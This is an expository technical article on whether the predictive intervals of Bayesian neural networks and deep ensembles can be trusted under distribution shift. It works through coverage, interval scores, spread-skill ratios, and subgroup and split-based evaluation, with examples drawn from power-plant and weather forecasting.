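# Can the uncertainty of Bayesian neural networks be trusted under distribution shift in physical forecasting?

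## Networks with sampled weights, their intervals, and distribution shift

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, the adjustable numbers that turn inputs into a prediction, whereas an ordinary network has one fixed value for each weight. To make a forecast, a program draws many complete sets of weights from the distribution, runs the network once with each set, and computes an interval from the spread of the outputs. Forecasters of weather, rivers, electricity demand and machine wear use such intervals to judge how far off a prediction may be. Researchers disagree about how far the intervals can be trusted under distribution shift, when conditions differ from those in the training data.

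A combined-cycle power plant burns gas in one turbine and uses the waste heat to drive another. Its output falls as the air gets hotter, and its operator has to schedule output a day ahead, even when the next day will be hotter than any in the plant's records. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, tested this situation with 9,568 hours of plant measurements. They trained forecasting models on hours from the coolest 75% of the records, then used each model to produce 95% intervals for the hottest 25%. A 95% interval should contain the true output 95 times in 100. The training hours include no examples at those temperatures, so the width of the interval has to come from the design of the network and the distribution over its weights.

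### One set of weights or many

A network passes its inputs through several layers, each of which multiplies what it receives by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums. When the target is a quantity such as power in megawatts, the final layer usually gives the mean of a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), and often its variance too. The notation p(y|x,w) means the probability that a network with weights w assigns to outcome y when the input is x. Ordinary training searches for the w that makes the recorded outcomes most probable and keeps only that one.

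That is a lot to throw away. A modern network has so many weights that the data leave much of the choice open, and many settings fit the cool hours about equally well while giving different answers for a hot one. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, describe ordinary training as a crude Bayesian calculation that piles all the probability on one point. The full calculation keeps the other candidates. It starts from a prior p(w), a distribution that describes which weights are plausible before any data arrive, and combines it with the training data D by Bayes' rule:

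p(w|D) ∝ p(D|w) p(w)

The result, p(w|D), is the posterior. Weights that fit the data well and were plausible to begin with get the most probability. The forecast for a new input x is then an average over all possible weights, each counted in proportion to its posterior probability:

p(y|x,D) = ∫ p(y|x,w) p(w|D) dw

Nobody can solve this integral exactly for a network of practical size. The usual substitute is a plain average over S sets of weights, w₁ to w_S, drawn from the posterior:

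p(y|x,D) ≈ (1/S) Σₛ p(y|x,wₛ)

Lawal and colleagues drew 100 sets of weights for each forecast. We can call any network that averages forecasts over sampled weights a "sampled-weight model", whether or not the weights come from a true posterior. Where the weights come from still matters, because drawing more sets reduces the noise in the average but doesn't correct the error from sampling the wrong distribution.

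### Three ways of drawing the weights

Mean-field variational inference replaces the posterior with something much simpler: an independent Gaussian for each weight, with its own mean μ and standard deviation σ. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, showed how to fit these means and deviations with the gradient methods that train ordinary networks. If q(w) is the simplified distribution, training maximises

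E_q[log p(D|w)] − KL(q(w) ‖ p(w))

The first term measures fit to the data, meaning how probable the training outcomes are, on average, under weights drawn from q. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q has moved from the prior and is zero when the two coincide. Maximising the first term minus the second is equivalent to minimising the divergence of q from the true posterior, because the two quantities differ only in sign and by a constant that does not depend on q. At each training step the program draws standard Gaussian noise ε for every weight, forms w = μ + σε, calculates how the objective changes with μ and σ, and adjusts both to increase it. The network now needs two numbers per weight, which doubles its parameters. *4D Parallelism Unlocks Exascale Bayesian Neural Networks for High-Fidelity Atmospheric Modeling* (Kieckhefen, Gutiérrez Hermosillo Muriedas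 and colleagues, 2026) scales the method up to BEAST, a global weather model of 700 million parameters trained with 96 weight draws on 384 supercomputer nodes. Treating the weights as independent remains a strong assumption at any scale, because in a real posterior a change in one weight often requires a compensating change in another.

Monte Carlo dropout needs no new training method. It uses dropout, an established way to reduce overfitting that switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step so that the network does not come to depend on any one of them. Practitioners normally turn dropout off when making predictions, but Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, kept it on. Each pass then runs the network with a different random selection of units switched off, which amounts to drawing a set of weights with random columns set to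 zero. Gal and Ghahramani derived a Bayesian interpretation in which dropout training brings the distribution of these reduced networks close to the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a layered statistical model that assigns probabilities to functions. They used 1,000 passes to draw their graphs and found that as few as ten gave a reasonable estimate. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, doubted the Bayesian interpretation because users often fix the dropout rate without reference to the data, whereas any sensible approximation to a posterior has to depend on the data.

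Markov chain sampling is designed to draw weights from the posterior itself. The program starts from some setting of the weights, proposes a move, accepts or rejects it by comparing the probabilities of the new and old settings, and repeats. A chain that runs long enough visits each region of weight space in proportion to its posterior probability. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the most accurate version in common use, follows the gradient to make long moves, but it takes an enormous amount of computing. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues spread the work over 512 specialised processors, and a single draw could take as much computing as tens of thousands of passes through the training data. They proposed the method for studying posteriors and did not recommend it for everyday forecasting. Faster variants use only part of the data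 at each step and omit the accept-or-reject test, which biases the draws. Even with the full method, there is no way to be sure that a chain has taken enough steps, according to *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022). Izmailov and colleagues checked theirs by comparing separate chains, which agreed well on most predictions but were plainly sampling different distributions for some individual weights.

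### Deep ensembles

Deep ensembles, the usual alternative to all of these methods, do not sample weights from a distribution. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues build one by training several networks of the same design, five by default, on the same data, each with a different random start and data order. Each network outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian. The forecast is an equally weighted mixture of these Gaussians, so it widens when the networks' predictions differ. Deep ensembles are popular partly because they are easy to implement with standard software. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) places them with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo among the accurate methods that need the most computation, and places Monte Carlo dropout among the less precise methods that need little.

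Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented deep ensembles as a non-Bayesian alternative. They argued that Bayesian averaging assumes one setting of the weights is right and averages only because there are not yet enough data to identify it, while an ensemble combines several models into a stronger one. Wilson and Izmailov reject this distinction because the members of a deep ensemble share one design, so with enough data they too should converge on a single answer, as a posterior does. More importantly, they argue, the forecast depends on an integral over the posterior, which can be approximated well without faithful posterior draws. Separate training runs tend to end in separate valleys of the error surface, where the networks represent different functions. Mean-field inference typically draws from a single valley, and those draws largely repeat one another, so five networks from different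 valleys can approximate the integral better than a hundred from one.

Izmailov and colleagues later gave this argument some support when they found that predictions from ensembles were closer to those from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo than predictions from standard variational inference were. "Approximately Bayesian" still seems a loose description, because the random starts, rather than the posterior, determine how much each valley counts. The label matters little to a forecaster, since deep ensembles and sampled-weight models both rely on disagreement among networks that all fit the training data. If that disagreement doesn't appear on the hot day, both give an interval that is too narrow.

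### What goes into an interval

Disagreement between the sampled networks accounts for only part of an interval's width. Even a perfect model of the power plant would miss individual readings slightly, because meters are noisy and unrecorded conditions vary. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, call this noise in the observations aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the model, which enough data would remove. In weather forecasting, the chaotic motion of the atmosphere is a source of aleatoric uncertainty, and gaps in the training record are a source of epistemic uncertainty.

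An identity from probability theory, the law of total variance, separates the two. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017) applies it to Bayesian networks. If draw s predicts mean μₛ and noise variance σₛ², and μ̄ is the average of the means, then

total variance ≈ (1/S) Σₛ (μₛ − μ̄)² + (1/S) Σₛ σₛ²

The spread of the sampled means is the epistemic part of the uncertainty, and the average predicted noise is the aleatoric part. In an invented example, four draws predict 430, 434, 438 and 442 megawatts for the hot day, each with a noise standard deviation of 4. The means average 436 and have a variance of 20. Adding the noise variance of 16 gives a total of 36, or a standard deviation of 6. The usual Gaussian rule of 1.96 standard deviations either way then gives a 95% interval from about 424 to 448 megawatts. If all four draws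 had predicted 436, the interval would have run only from about 428 to 444, and nothing would have marked the day as unusual. The noise term does little to widen the interval on such a day. In Gal and Ghahramani's version of dropout, it is the same for all inputs. In the networks of Lawal and colleagues, it varies with the input, but the part of the network that predicts it was trained only on the cooler hours.

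The split gives two kinds of interval that are easy to confuse. A credible interval contains a stated share of the model's posterior probability. For the underlying function (the plant's average output under given conditions), it uses only the epistemic variance, and in the example it runs from about 427 to 445 megawatts. A prediction interval is meant to contain a new observation, so it adds the noise and widens to 424 to 448 megawatts. Meter readings are new observations and should be checked against the prediction interval, because checking them against the credible interval would count too many misses even if the posterior were perfect.

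In both cases the 95% figure comes from a calculation inside the model. Coverage, the share of true values that fall inside the interval, also depends on the plant, and only measurements can establish it.

Engineers may also see these terms used differently. Wu, Moloko and colleagues (2025) explain in *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications* that analysts of physical models often refuse to put a probability distribution on epistemic uncertainty and only set bounds on it. A Bayesian neural network expresses both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty as probabilities, so it represents a lack of knowledge about hot days as a specific number of megawatts.

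### Three kinds of shift

Developers commonly test a forecasting model on a random sample of held-back records. These records are in distribution, meaning they come from the same distribution as the training data. Data in deployment can depart from that distribution in three ways, and Lawal and colleagues built tests of each.

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes while the relation between input and outcome stays the same. For example, a warm summer may bring the plant many more hot hours than the training records contain, though all at temperatures the records include. The model has training data at those temperatures, but less than it has for typical hours.

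Extrapolation means that the test inputs lie outside the range of the training inputs, as on the record-breaking day. The plant's physics may be the same, but no past measurement shows how the plant behaves at the new temperature.

Conditional shift is a change in the relation between input and outcome, and it can happen while the inputs look familiar. Lawal and colleagues used data from a cheap air-quality sensor placed beside a certified carbon monoxide analyser on a city road in Italy. They trained on the hours before 1 December 2004 and tested on the hours after it. For any single input variable, at most 1.6% of the later points fell outside the earlier range. Yet winter conditions and the ageing of the sensor had changed how much carbon monoxide a given sensor response corresponded to. A sampled-weight model computes its interval from the inputs, so nothing in particular makes the interval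 widen when the inputs look normal. Extrapolation, by contrast, can be seen in the inputs, and most of the argument about trust concerns whether the intervals respond to it.

Researchers hold four views on whether these intervals can be trusted under distribution shift. Wilson and Izmailov expect the intervals to widen away from the training data, because the sampled networks all fit that data but can differ elsewhere. A second group accepts this reasoning for the exact posterior but argues that approximate inference, especially mean-field inference, keeps the intervals from widening as they should. A third group blames the prior and the model, and can cite Izmailov and colleagues, whose networks generalised poorly under shift even when the weights were sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Lawal and colleagues argue that no method that learns only from past data can guarantee coverage outside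 the range of that data. They include conformal prediction, which sets interval widths from errors on held-out records.

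## How coverage is measured and what it can hide

Most of the evidence for and against these views consists of coverage figures. To get one, a researcher takes n cases that the network did not train on, has the network produce an interval from lᵢ to uᵢ for each, and counts how many contain the true outcome yᵢ:

coverage = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[lᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ uᵢ]

The term after the summation sign equals 1 when the interval contains the outcome and 0 otherwise. Intervals with a nominal level of 1 − α should miss the outcome a fraction α of the time, so α is 0.05 at the 95% level. At that level, measured coverage near 0.95 can come from unusable intervals, and coverage well below 0.95 can come from checking the wrong interval or too few cases.

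### Width and the interval score

An interval from zero to infinity always contains the output of a power plant. Researchers therefore report sharpness alongside coverage, usually as the average width divided by some measure R of how much the outcome varies:

normalised width = (1/(nR)) Σᵢ (uᵢ − lᵢ)

Lawal and colleagues set R to the range of outcomes in the whole dataset. One of their non-neural models covered every test case from a ship's gas turbine, but its intervals were twice as wide as that range. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2020), in *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures*, divide by the standard deviation of the training outcomes instead. If outcomes follow a Gaussian distribution, an interval 3.92 standard deviations wide, centered on their average, covers 95% of them with no model at all, so a forecaster needs to reach that coverage with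 narrower intervals. *TabReliBench* (2026), a benchmark for models of tabular data, uses the standard deviation of the test outcomes. That choice can mislead under shift, because a plant's output probably varies less within the hottest hours than over the full record, and an interval of the same width in megawatts would then look wider relative to that variation.

A method can score well on both coverage and average width while some of its intervals are useless. *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (Min, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two doctors whose records show that 60% of patients recover within four years and 80% within five. Alice tells each patient "zero to four years". Bob tells a random three quarters of his patients "zero to five years" and the rest "zero to zero". Both reach 60% coverage, and Bob's average width is 3.75 years against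 Alice's 4, even though a quarter of his forecasts are worthless.

The Winkler score, also called the interval score, makes such tricks expensive. For one case it is

score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the nearer end, if y lies outside)

and lower is better. At the 95% level, 2/α is 40. An interval of width 4 scores 4 if it contains the truth. If it misses by 0.5, it scores 4 + 40 × 0.5 = 24. The factor of 40 is no accident. Raising the upper end by one unit adds 1 to every score and saves 40 whenever the truth lies beyond the new end, so the change pays only while more than one case in 40, or 2.5%, lies above. The same holds at the lower end, and the best expected score therefore goes to the interval that leaves exactly 2.5% on each side. At Bob's 60% level the factor is 5, and a patient who recovers after three years adds 15 to his score each time he says "zero to zero".

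A good interval score doesn't guarantee coverage. Narrow intervals that miss often, but only by a little, can score well. In the benchmark by Lawal and colleagues, a method with 81% coverage had the best average rank under mild shift.

### Scoring the whole forecast

A reliability diagram shows a forecast's coverage at several nominal levels, rather than just one. It plots observed coverage against nominal coverage, and points below the diagonal mean that the intervals are too narrow. Weather forecasters draw a similar diagram for events. For example, heavy rain should fall on about 30% of the days for which it was forecast with 30% probability. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, point out that small ensembles tilt this curve so that forecasts look overconfident even when the ensemble members are statistically indistinguishable from the truth.

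Several summaries reduce the diagram to a single number. Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025), in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, take the root mean squared gap between coverage and nominal level at 50%, 75%, 90% and 95%. On building energy-efficiency data, the gap was 0.032 for networks sampled with a self-tuning form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 0.215 for a deep ensemble, while on protein data the two were practically equal. The test cases all came from the same datasets as the training cases. Squaring removes the gap's sign, so Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, add the average of nominal level minus coverage, which is positive for overconfident models.

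The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, grades the full distribution:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − H(x − y))² dx

Here F(x) is the forecast probability of an outcome at or below x, and H is a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the true outcome y. The score has the same units as the outcome, and lower is better. For a single-number forecast, it equals the absolute error.

CRPS penalizes overconfidence rather lightly. Suppose the power plant in the invented example produces 450 megawatts. The original forecast, with a mean of 436 and a standard deviation of 6, has a CRPS of 10.7. An overconfident forecast with the same mean and a standard deviation of 3 has a CRPS of 12.3, about 16% higher. Their 95% interval scores are 113 and 337. The CRPS is therefore of little use here to someone who cares about rare large misses.

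Both scores also improve when only the accuracy of the predictions improves. In tests on blood glucose data, Adler and colleagues found that a close relative of the CRPS largely tracked point accuracy, and that ranking models by it wrongly placed a classical time-series model first for calibration. A better score is therefore hard to interpret as evidence that uncertainty can be trusted under shift unless coverage and width are reported with it.

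### The spread-skill ratio

Weather forecasters often work with ensembles of M forecasts and compare two quantities. Spread is the square root of the average variance among the members. Skill, despite its name, is an error: the root mean squared error of the ensemble mean. In a perfect ensemble the truth behaves like one more member. If the members have variance σ², the squared distance from the truth to the ensemble mean then averages σ² for the truth's own variation plus σ²/M for the sampling error of the mean. That gives the corrected ratio in *GenCast* (2023), which describes a machine-learning weather model of that name:

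spread-skill ratio = √((M + 1)/M) × spread / skill

*Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) corrects the error rather than the spread in the ratio of spread to error. With either correction, the ratio equals 1 for a perfect ensemble. A ratio of 0.8 suggests that the spread is a fifth too small, but a constant bias can also lower the ratio by increasing the error without changing the spread.

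A ratio of 1 between an ensemble's average variance and its average squared error can hide poor calibration. Suppose a large ensemble has a variance of 4 every day, while its squared error averages 1 on calm days and 7 on stormy ones. If the two kinds of day are equally common, the ratio is exactly 1, even though the ensemble is too confident on stormy days. Dirkson and Buehner prove that the ratio can also equal 1 when the forecasts vary more or less over the season than the real weather does. They warn that tuning an ensemble to improve this ratio can make its forecasts worse.

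One remedy is to sort the forecasts by their variance and plot squared error against it, which should give a slope of 1. But small ensembles give poor estimates of variance, which flattens the slope. *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates* (2026) found flattened slopes even in a test without true forecast error. In forecasts several weeks ahead from the European weather centre ECMWF, only about 15% of the area had slopes that differed significantly from those the limited ensemble size would explain. Deep ensembles usually have five members, so this problem presumably affects them badly.

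### Checking the wrong band

Checking new observations against the credible interval can make a well-calibrated network look far too confident. If a network's epistemic standard deviation is 0.3 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.0, the 95% credible interval extends 1.96 × 0.3 = 0.59 on either side of the prediction. New observations scatter around the prediction with a standard deviation of √(0.3² + 1.0²) = 1.04, so only about 43% of them fall inside that interval. The 95% prediction interval, which includes the noise, extends 2.05 on either side.

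Kompa and colleagues built intervals from the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the predictions, using 40 networks for ensembles and 200 predictions for dropout, and compared them with recorded outcomes. They describe no added noise term for either method. Both fell well short of 95% coverage on ordinary test data, and some of that shortfall probably reflects the missing noise rather than too little disagreement among the predictions. The spread-skill ratio has the same weakness when noise-free ensemble predictions are compared with noisy measurements. Dirkson and Buehner give a version that subtracts the variance of the observation error.

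The opposite mistake is harder to notice. If a network with the same numbers omits its epistemic uncertainty, its interval extends 1.96 either way and still covers about 94% of new observations, because the noise term almost completely masks the omission. Good coverage on familiar data is therefore poor evidence that the epistemic uncertainty will be reliable under extrapolation.

Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2021), in *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?*, demonstrated the effect with simulated data, where they knew the true function. They compared Monte Carlo dropout with an ensemble of 50 networks, each trained on a random resample of the data. Over 100 simulations, both methods' prediction intervals had coverage close to the nominal 80% and 90%. But their bands for the true function contained its value in every simulation at some inputs and hardly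 ever at others.

### What an average conceals

A model whose intervals cover 97% of outcomes for 90% of cases and 60% for the other 10% has an overall coverage of 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.93, which looks like a slight shortfall. If that 10% consists of the hottest days, the intervals miss 40% of outcomes when demand for cooling peaks.

Average coverage can even make the worse method look better. In another simulation by Sluijterman and colleagues, the noise increased with distance from the centre of the data, but both methods assumed constant noise. The resampled ensemble's 90% intervals covered 86% of observations and dropout's covered 83%, so the ensemble appeared better. But the ensemble's coverage at individual inputs was much further from 90%, with a mean squared deviation about twice that of dropout.

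The standard precaution is to divide the test cases into groups, compute coverage in each, and report the lowest value, called the worst-subgroup coverage. Lawal and colleagues, for example, grouped the power plant's hours by humidity. Cases can also be grouped by their predicted uncertainty. *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics* (2023) distinguishes consistency, which requires correct coverage for both narrow and wide intervals, from adaptivity, which requires correct coverage across different inputs.

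Coverage can also fail in regions that predefined groups don't isolate. Worst-slab coverage, as described in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025), is a way to find them. It picks many random directions in the input space, orders the cases along each, and finds the stretch, or slab, with the lowest coverage that still holds some minimum share of the cases. On small test sets this makes the intervals look worse than they are, because a wide enough search will find a slab where coverage is low by chance. *TabReliBench* therefore searches one half of the test cases and measures coverage in the chosen slab on the other half. Braun and colleagues prefer to train a second model to predict from the inputs whether each interval will contain the true value. If its predictions on unseen cases are better than a constant guess of 95%, coverage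 must depend on the inputs.

Ideally, coverage would be 95% at every input. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains why no method can guarantee this without assumptions. The plant might behave differently at exactly 31.7 °C, and a finite record will almost certainly contain no hour at that temperature. Unless an assumption rules out a sudden jump there, the interval has to allow for any output. When inputs vary continuously, a method with this guarantee must produce intervals of infinite expected width at almost every input.

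A weaker requirement, that every group making up at least a tenth of cases have 95% coverage, is nearly as demanding. Intervals with 99.5% overall coverage would meet it, since a miss rate above 5% in a tenth of cases would alone push the overall miss rate above 0.5%. Such intervals are very wide, and Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better if the guarantee must hold for all possible groups. Useful guarantees need either a short list of groups or an assumption about the process, such as smoothness. A particular network may still have good coverage everywhere, because the theorem only limits what can be guaranteed. Sluijterman and colleagues propose checking this by simulating new outcomes from a known function about 100 times and computing coverage separately at each input, though the result depends on how well the simulation resembles the real process.

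### How precise a coverage figure is

Coverage from a finite test set has a sampling error. With n independent cases and a true coverage of c, its standard error is

√(c(1 − c)/n)

For a nominal level of c = 0.95 and 100 cases, the standard error of the measured coverage is 2.2 percentage points. A measured coverage of 91% is then less than two standard errors below the nominal level and could easily be due to chance.

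The problem is worse for subgroups because they contain fewer cases. *Colorful Pinball* (2025) recommends hundreds of cases per group for percentage-point precision. Lawal and colleagues included groups with as few as 15 cases, for which the standard error is 5.6 points, although they also averaged over repeated runs. Selecting the group with the lowest measured coverage also biases the result downward. If five groups of 100 cases each have a true coverage of 95%, the lowest measured coverage will be about 92.5% on average.

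Hours of weather or machine data are rarely independent. If a network underestimates output at noon during a heatwave, it will probably do so at one o'clock as well. Suppose that 2,000 hours fall into spells of about 40 hours, and that within each spell the network's intervals either all contain the outcome or all miss it. The data then provide only about as much evidence as 50 independent hours. The standard error of the measured coverage is 3.1 percentage points, rather than the 0.5 that the formula for independent cases would give.

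Sampled-weight models add another source of dependence, because all their forecasts share the same weights. Sluijterman and colleagues illustrate this with the line y = ax, where the slope a is the only unknown. A perfect procedure gives a 95% interval for a that contains the true slope in 95% of training sets. But for any one training set, the resulting band either contains the whole line or misses it everywhere except at x = 0, so coverage of the function is either 1 or 0. Real networks are more flexible and the dependence is weaker, but removing it takes new training data, not more test cases. Retraining on the same record with different random seeds shows how much the training procedure varies, but it adds no independent data, so an unusual summer in that record is still a single sample.

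### Random and physical splits

The power-plant records belong to a set of ten datasets that researchers have used for years to compare uncertainty methods. Sluijterman and colleagues describe the usual procedure, which is to train on a random 90% of the records, test on the other 10%, and repeat this 20 times. Because the split is random, the test hours come from the same distribution as the training hours, so the procedure does not test the methods under shift, however many times it is repeated. In records ordered in time, a test hour may even fall between two training hours with almost the same weather.

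To test a shift, researchers have to split the data along it, and the choice of split decides what they learn:

- A split by season or date tests a model on weather and equipment that have changed since training. It may combine covariate shift with conditional shift.
- Splitting by site keeps whole rivers, weather stations or buildings out of training. The new site may differ in ways that the inputs do not record, such as soil or insulation.
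- A split by machine tests whether the intervals allow for differences between individual units; with rows from one engine on both sides, an unseen engine looks easier to predict than it is.
- Splitting by a physical variable, such as temperature or speed, and training only below a threshold forces the model to extrapolate.

Low coverage on the shifted cases doesn't prove that the shift caused it, since the intervals may have been too narrow from the start. *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (2023) therefore first adjusts each method's intervals until their coverage on validation data exactly equals the nominal level. A large shortfall on the shifted test set is then unlikely to come from poor initial calibration. A single split still tests only one shift, so good coverage through one winter doesn't show how the same network would do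 in a colder one.

### Coverage, ranking and warning

When researchers call a model's uncertainty reliable, they may have checked any of three properties: whether the intervals contain the true value as often as their stated probability implies, whether wider intervals go with larger errors, or whether the intervals widen when conditions depart from the training data. Each property needs its own measurement, and a model can have one without the others.

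Ranking is usually measured by the Spearman correlation between interval width and absolute error, which depends only on the order of the widths and the order of the errors. Dividing all the widths by ten therefore leaves the correlation unchanged but greatly reduces coverage. Under the hardest shifts in the benchmark by Lawal and colleagues, the deep ensemble had a median correlation of 0.65 but covered only 60% of outcomes. Intervals of constant width can have perfect coverage on average, but they can't show which forecasts are likely to have larger errors. Even an ideal forecast would not reach a correlation of 1, because chance makes some errors small when the uncertainty is large.

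A researcher can check whether a model flags unfamiliar inputs by comparing its widths on familiar and unfamiliar inputs, without knowing any outcomes. Kompa and colleagues shifted images of handwritten digits sideways and measured the size of the prediction sets from variational inference (the number of digits in each set, which is the equivalent of width). Set size had a correlation of 0.9 with the severity of the shift. Coverage still fell as the shift grew, for all seven models they tested, because the sets did not grow enough to maintain it.

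Sluijterman and colleagues trained networks on data with a sparse region in the middle and built 80% prediction intervals. Monte Carlo dropout covered 83% of test observations, closer to the target than the resampled ensemble's 87%. But dropout's confidence band for the underlying function was narrower in the sparse region than where data were plentiful, while the ensemble's band widened there, as it should. Choosing between the two by coverage would therefore have favoured dropout, even though its uncertainty was misleading on unfamiliar inputs.

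The property that matters depends on how the forecast is used. A plant operator who sets reserve capacity from the end of an interval needs correct coverage. An engineer who can inspect only the ten most doubtful forecasts each day needs them ranked correctly by uncertainty, even if the interval widths are on the wrong scale. A control system that hands over to a human when conditions look new needs an uncertainty estimate that flags those conditions.

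## The case for trusting sampled weights away from the training data

In principle, a sampled-weight model's intervals can have guaranteed coverage even in conditions that nobody has recorded. If the true process is a random draw from the prior and the model, and the program computes the posterior exactly, a 95% interval contains the truth 95% of the time on average, on record-breaking days as well as ordinary ones.

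### The coverage theorem

Suppose nature draws a set of weights w from the prior p(w), and the network with those weights generates both the training data D and a new outcome y at input x. Given D, the new outcome then has exactly the distribution p(y|x,D) that a Bayesian forecast assigns to it. Let C(D) be an interval that holds 95% of that distribution. The proof takes two lines:

P(y ∈ C(D) | D) = 0.95 for every D, by the construction of C(D)

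P(y ∈ C(D)) = E_D[P(y ∈ C(D) | D)] = E_D[0.95] = 0.95

E_D is the average over all training sets that could have arisen. The same two-line proof works for a credible interval if the value of the underlying function replaces y. The proof does not depend on the distance between x and the training inputs. Where the data barely constrain the outcome at x, p(y|x,D) is broad, and the interval widens by the right amount.

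The theorem rests on three premises:

- The prior and the model are right, meaning that the true process behaves like a random draw from them.
- The program computes the posterior accurately.
- The relation between input and outcome is the same in deployment as it was in the training data.

Critics each reject one of these assumptions. Some doubt the prior and the model, others doubt the computation, and Lawal and colleagues point out that past data can't show whether the relation still holds outside the range the data cover. The forecaster must also choose the input x without knowing the outcome, which matters when researchers pick famous storms as test cases.

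The theorem averages coverage over possible truths as well as datasets. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) distinguishes this prior-averaged coverage from coverage at one fixed truth, which credible intervals do not generally guarantee. *Interval estimation in the presence of nuisance parameters. 1. Bayesian approach* (Heinrich, Blocker and colleagues, 2004) proves the theorem for counting experiments in particle physics, but warns that in some problems a 95% credible interval has zero coverage at certain true values. It calls the average result "of academic rather than practical interest", especially with a flat prior, because very large values of the unknown quantity then dominate the average and physicists mostly care about small ones.

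Gustafson and Greenland (2009), in *Interval Estimation for Messy Observational Data*, give more weight to the average. They imagine a laboratory that applies one method to many different problems, and argue that the share of its intervals that contain the true value is what matters in practice. A company that fits the same kind of network to hundreds of power plants is in a similar position. The operator of a single plant has only one draw from the prior, and the intervals for that draw may be right less often than the average.

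Gustafson and Greenland also tested how a wrong prior affects coverage, using 500,000 simulated studies in which most effects were close to zero. With the right prior, 95% credible intervals covered 95.0% of the true effects and were about half as long as conventional confidence intervals. Coverage was between 95.8% and 97.3% with priors that were too wide, and between 89.8% and 92.1% with priors that were too narrow. So a prior need not be perfect, and one that is too wide is safer than one that is too narrow. But every simulated study measured the effect of interest directly, which limited the damage a bad prior could do, whereas extrapolated predictions depend more on the prior.

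### A line through the origin

The simplest sampled-weight model has a single weight. Suppose outcomes follow y = wx plus Gaussian noise with variance 1, and the prior for the slope w is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The training inputs all lie between −1 and 1, and their squares sum to 10. For a Gaussian model like this one, Bayes' rule adds precisions (inverse variances). The prior contributes 1 and the data contribute 10, so the posterior variance of the slope is 1/11. At a new input x, the uncertainty about the slope is multiplied by x, and

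predictive variance = 1 + x²/11

The last column of the table shows the results of using only the best estimate of the slope and building the interval from the noise alone, so that it extends 1.96 on either side of the prediction at every input.

| Input x | Standard deviation from the slope | Predictive standard deviation | 95% interval, either way | Coverage if the slope is treated as known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
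| 1 | 0.30 | 1.04 | 2.05 | 94% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.81 | 3.55 | 72% |
| 10 | 3.02 | 3.18 | 6.23 | 46% |

At the edge of the training range, the two forecasters are nearly indistinguishable. At ten times that distance, the forecaster that ignores uncertainty about the slope misses more than half of the outcomes, while the Bayesian forecaster still covers 95%, even though the training data include no outcomes beyond x = 1.

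The example also shows that coverage can be correct on average over the prior but too low for particular slopes. The posterior mean pulls the estimated slope slightly towards zero, by a factor of 10/11. If the true slope is 1, this hardly matters, and coverage at x = 10 is 95%. If the true slope is 3, the estimate is too low by 0.27 on average, which makes the prediction at x = 10 too low by 2.7, and coverage there falls to 87%. If the true slope is 5, coverage falls to 71%. Average coverage is still 95% because slopes that steep are very rare under the prior and slopes near zero get slightly more than 95%.

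A moderately wrong prior does little harm here. If true slopes had a variance of 2 rather than 1, coverage at x = 10 would still be about 94%, because the data carry ten times as much weight as the prior. Coverage depends far more on the straight-line model. The forecaster knows the truth is a straight line, so each training point carries information about x = 10. If the truth curved beyond x = 1, the interval would no longer be reliable.

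### From one weight to a network

Neural networks are far more flexible than a line, and people who trust them under shift see this as an advantage. Suppose a network for the power plant has a unit that switches on only above 30 °C, and every training hour was cooler. The unit's output is zero in all of those hours, so the weight that connects it to the next layer has no effect on the fit, and Bayes' rule leaves that weight with its full prior spread. On a hot day the unit switches on, and the sampled networks give different forecasts because they use very different values for the weight. Wilson and Izmailov expect, for this reason, that networks with similar predictions on the training data will differ elsewhere. How much the forecasts differ therefore depends on the prior.

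Clare, Sonnewald and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Bayesian Neural Networks*, rely on this behaviour in oceanography. They trained a small Bayesian network to sort regions of the ocean into dynamical regimes, intending to apply it to a changed climate. They note that neural networks in climate science have to learn from historical data and that ordinary ones are often overconfident. They argue that users can judge from a Bayesian network's uncertainty when to rely on it in conditions far from any in its training data. Their example is the Southern Ocean, where winds will change and conditions are already extreme.

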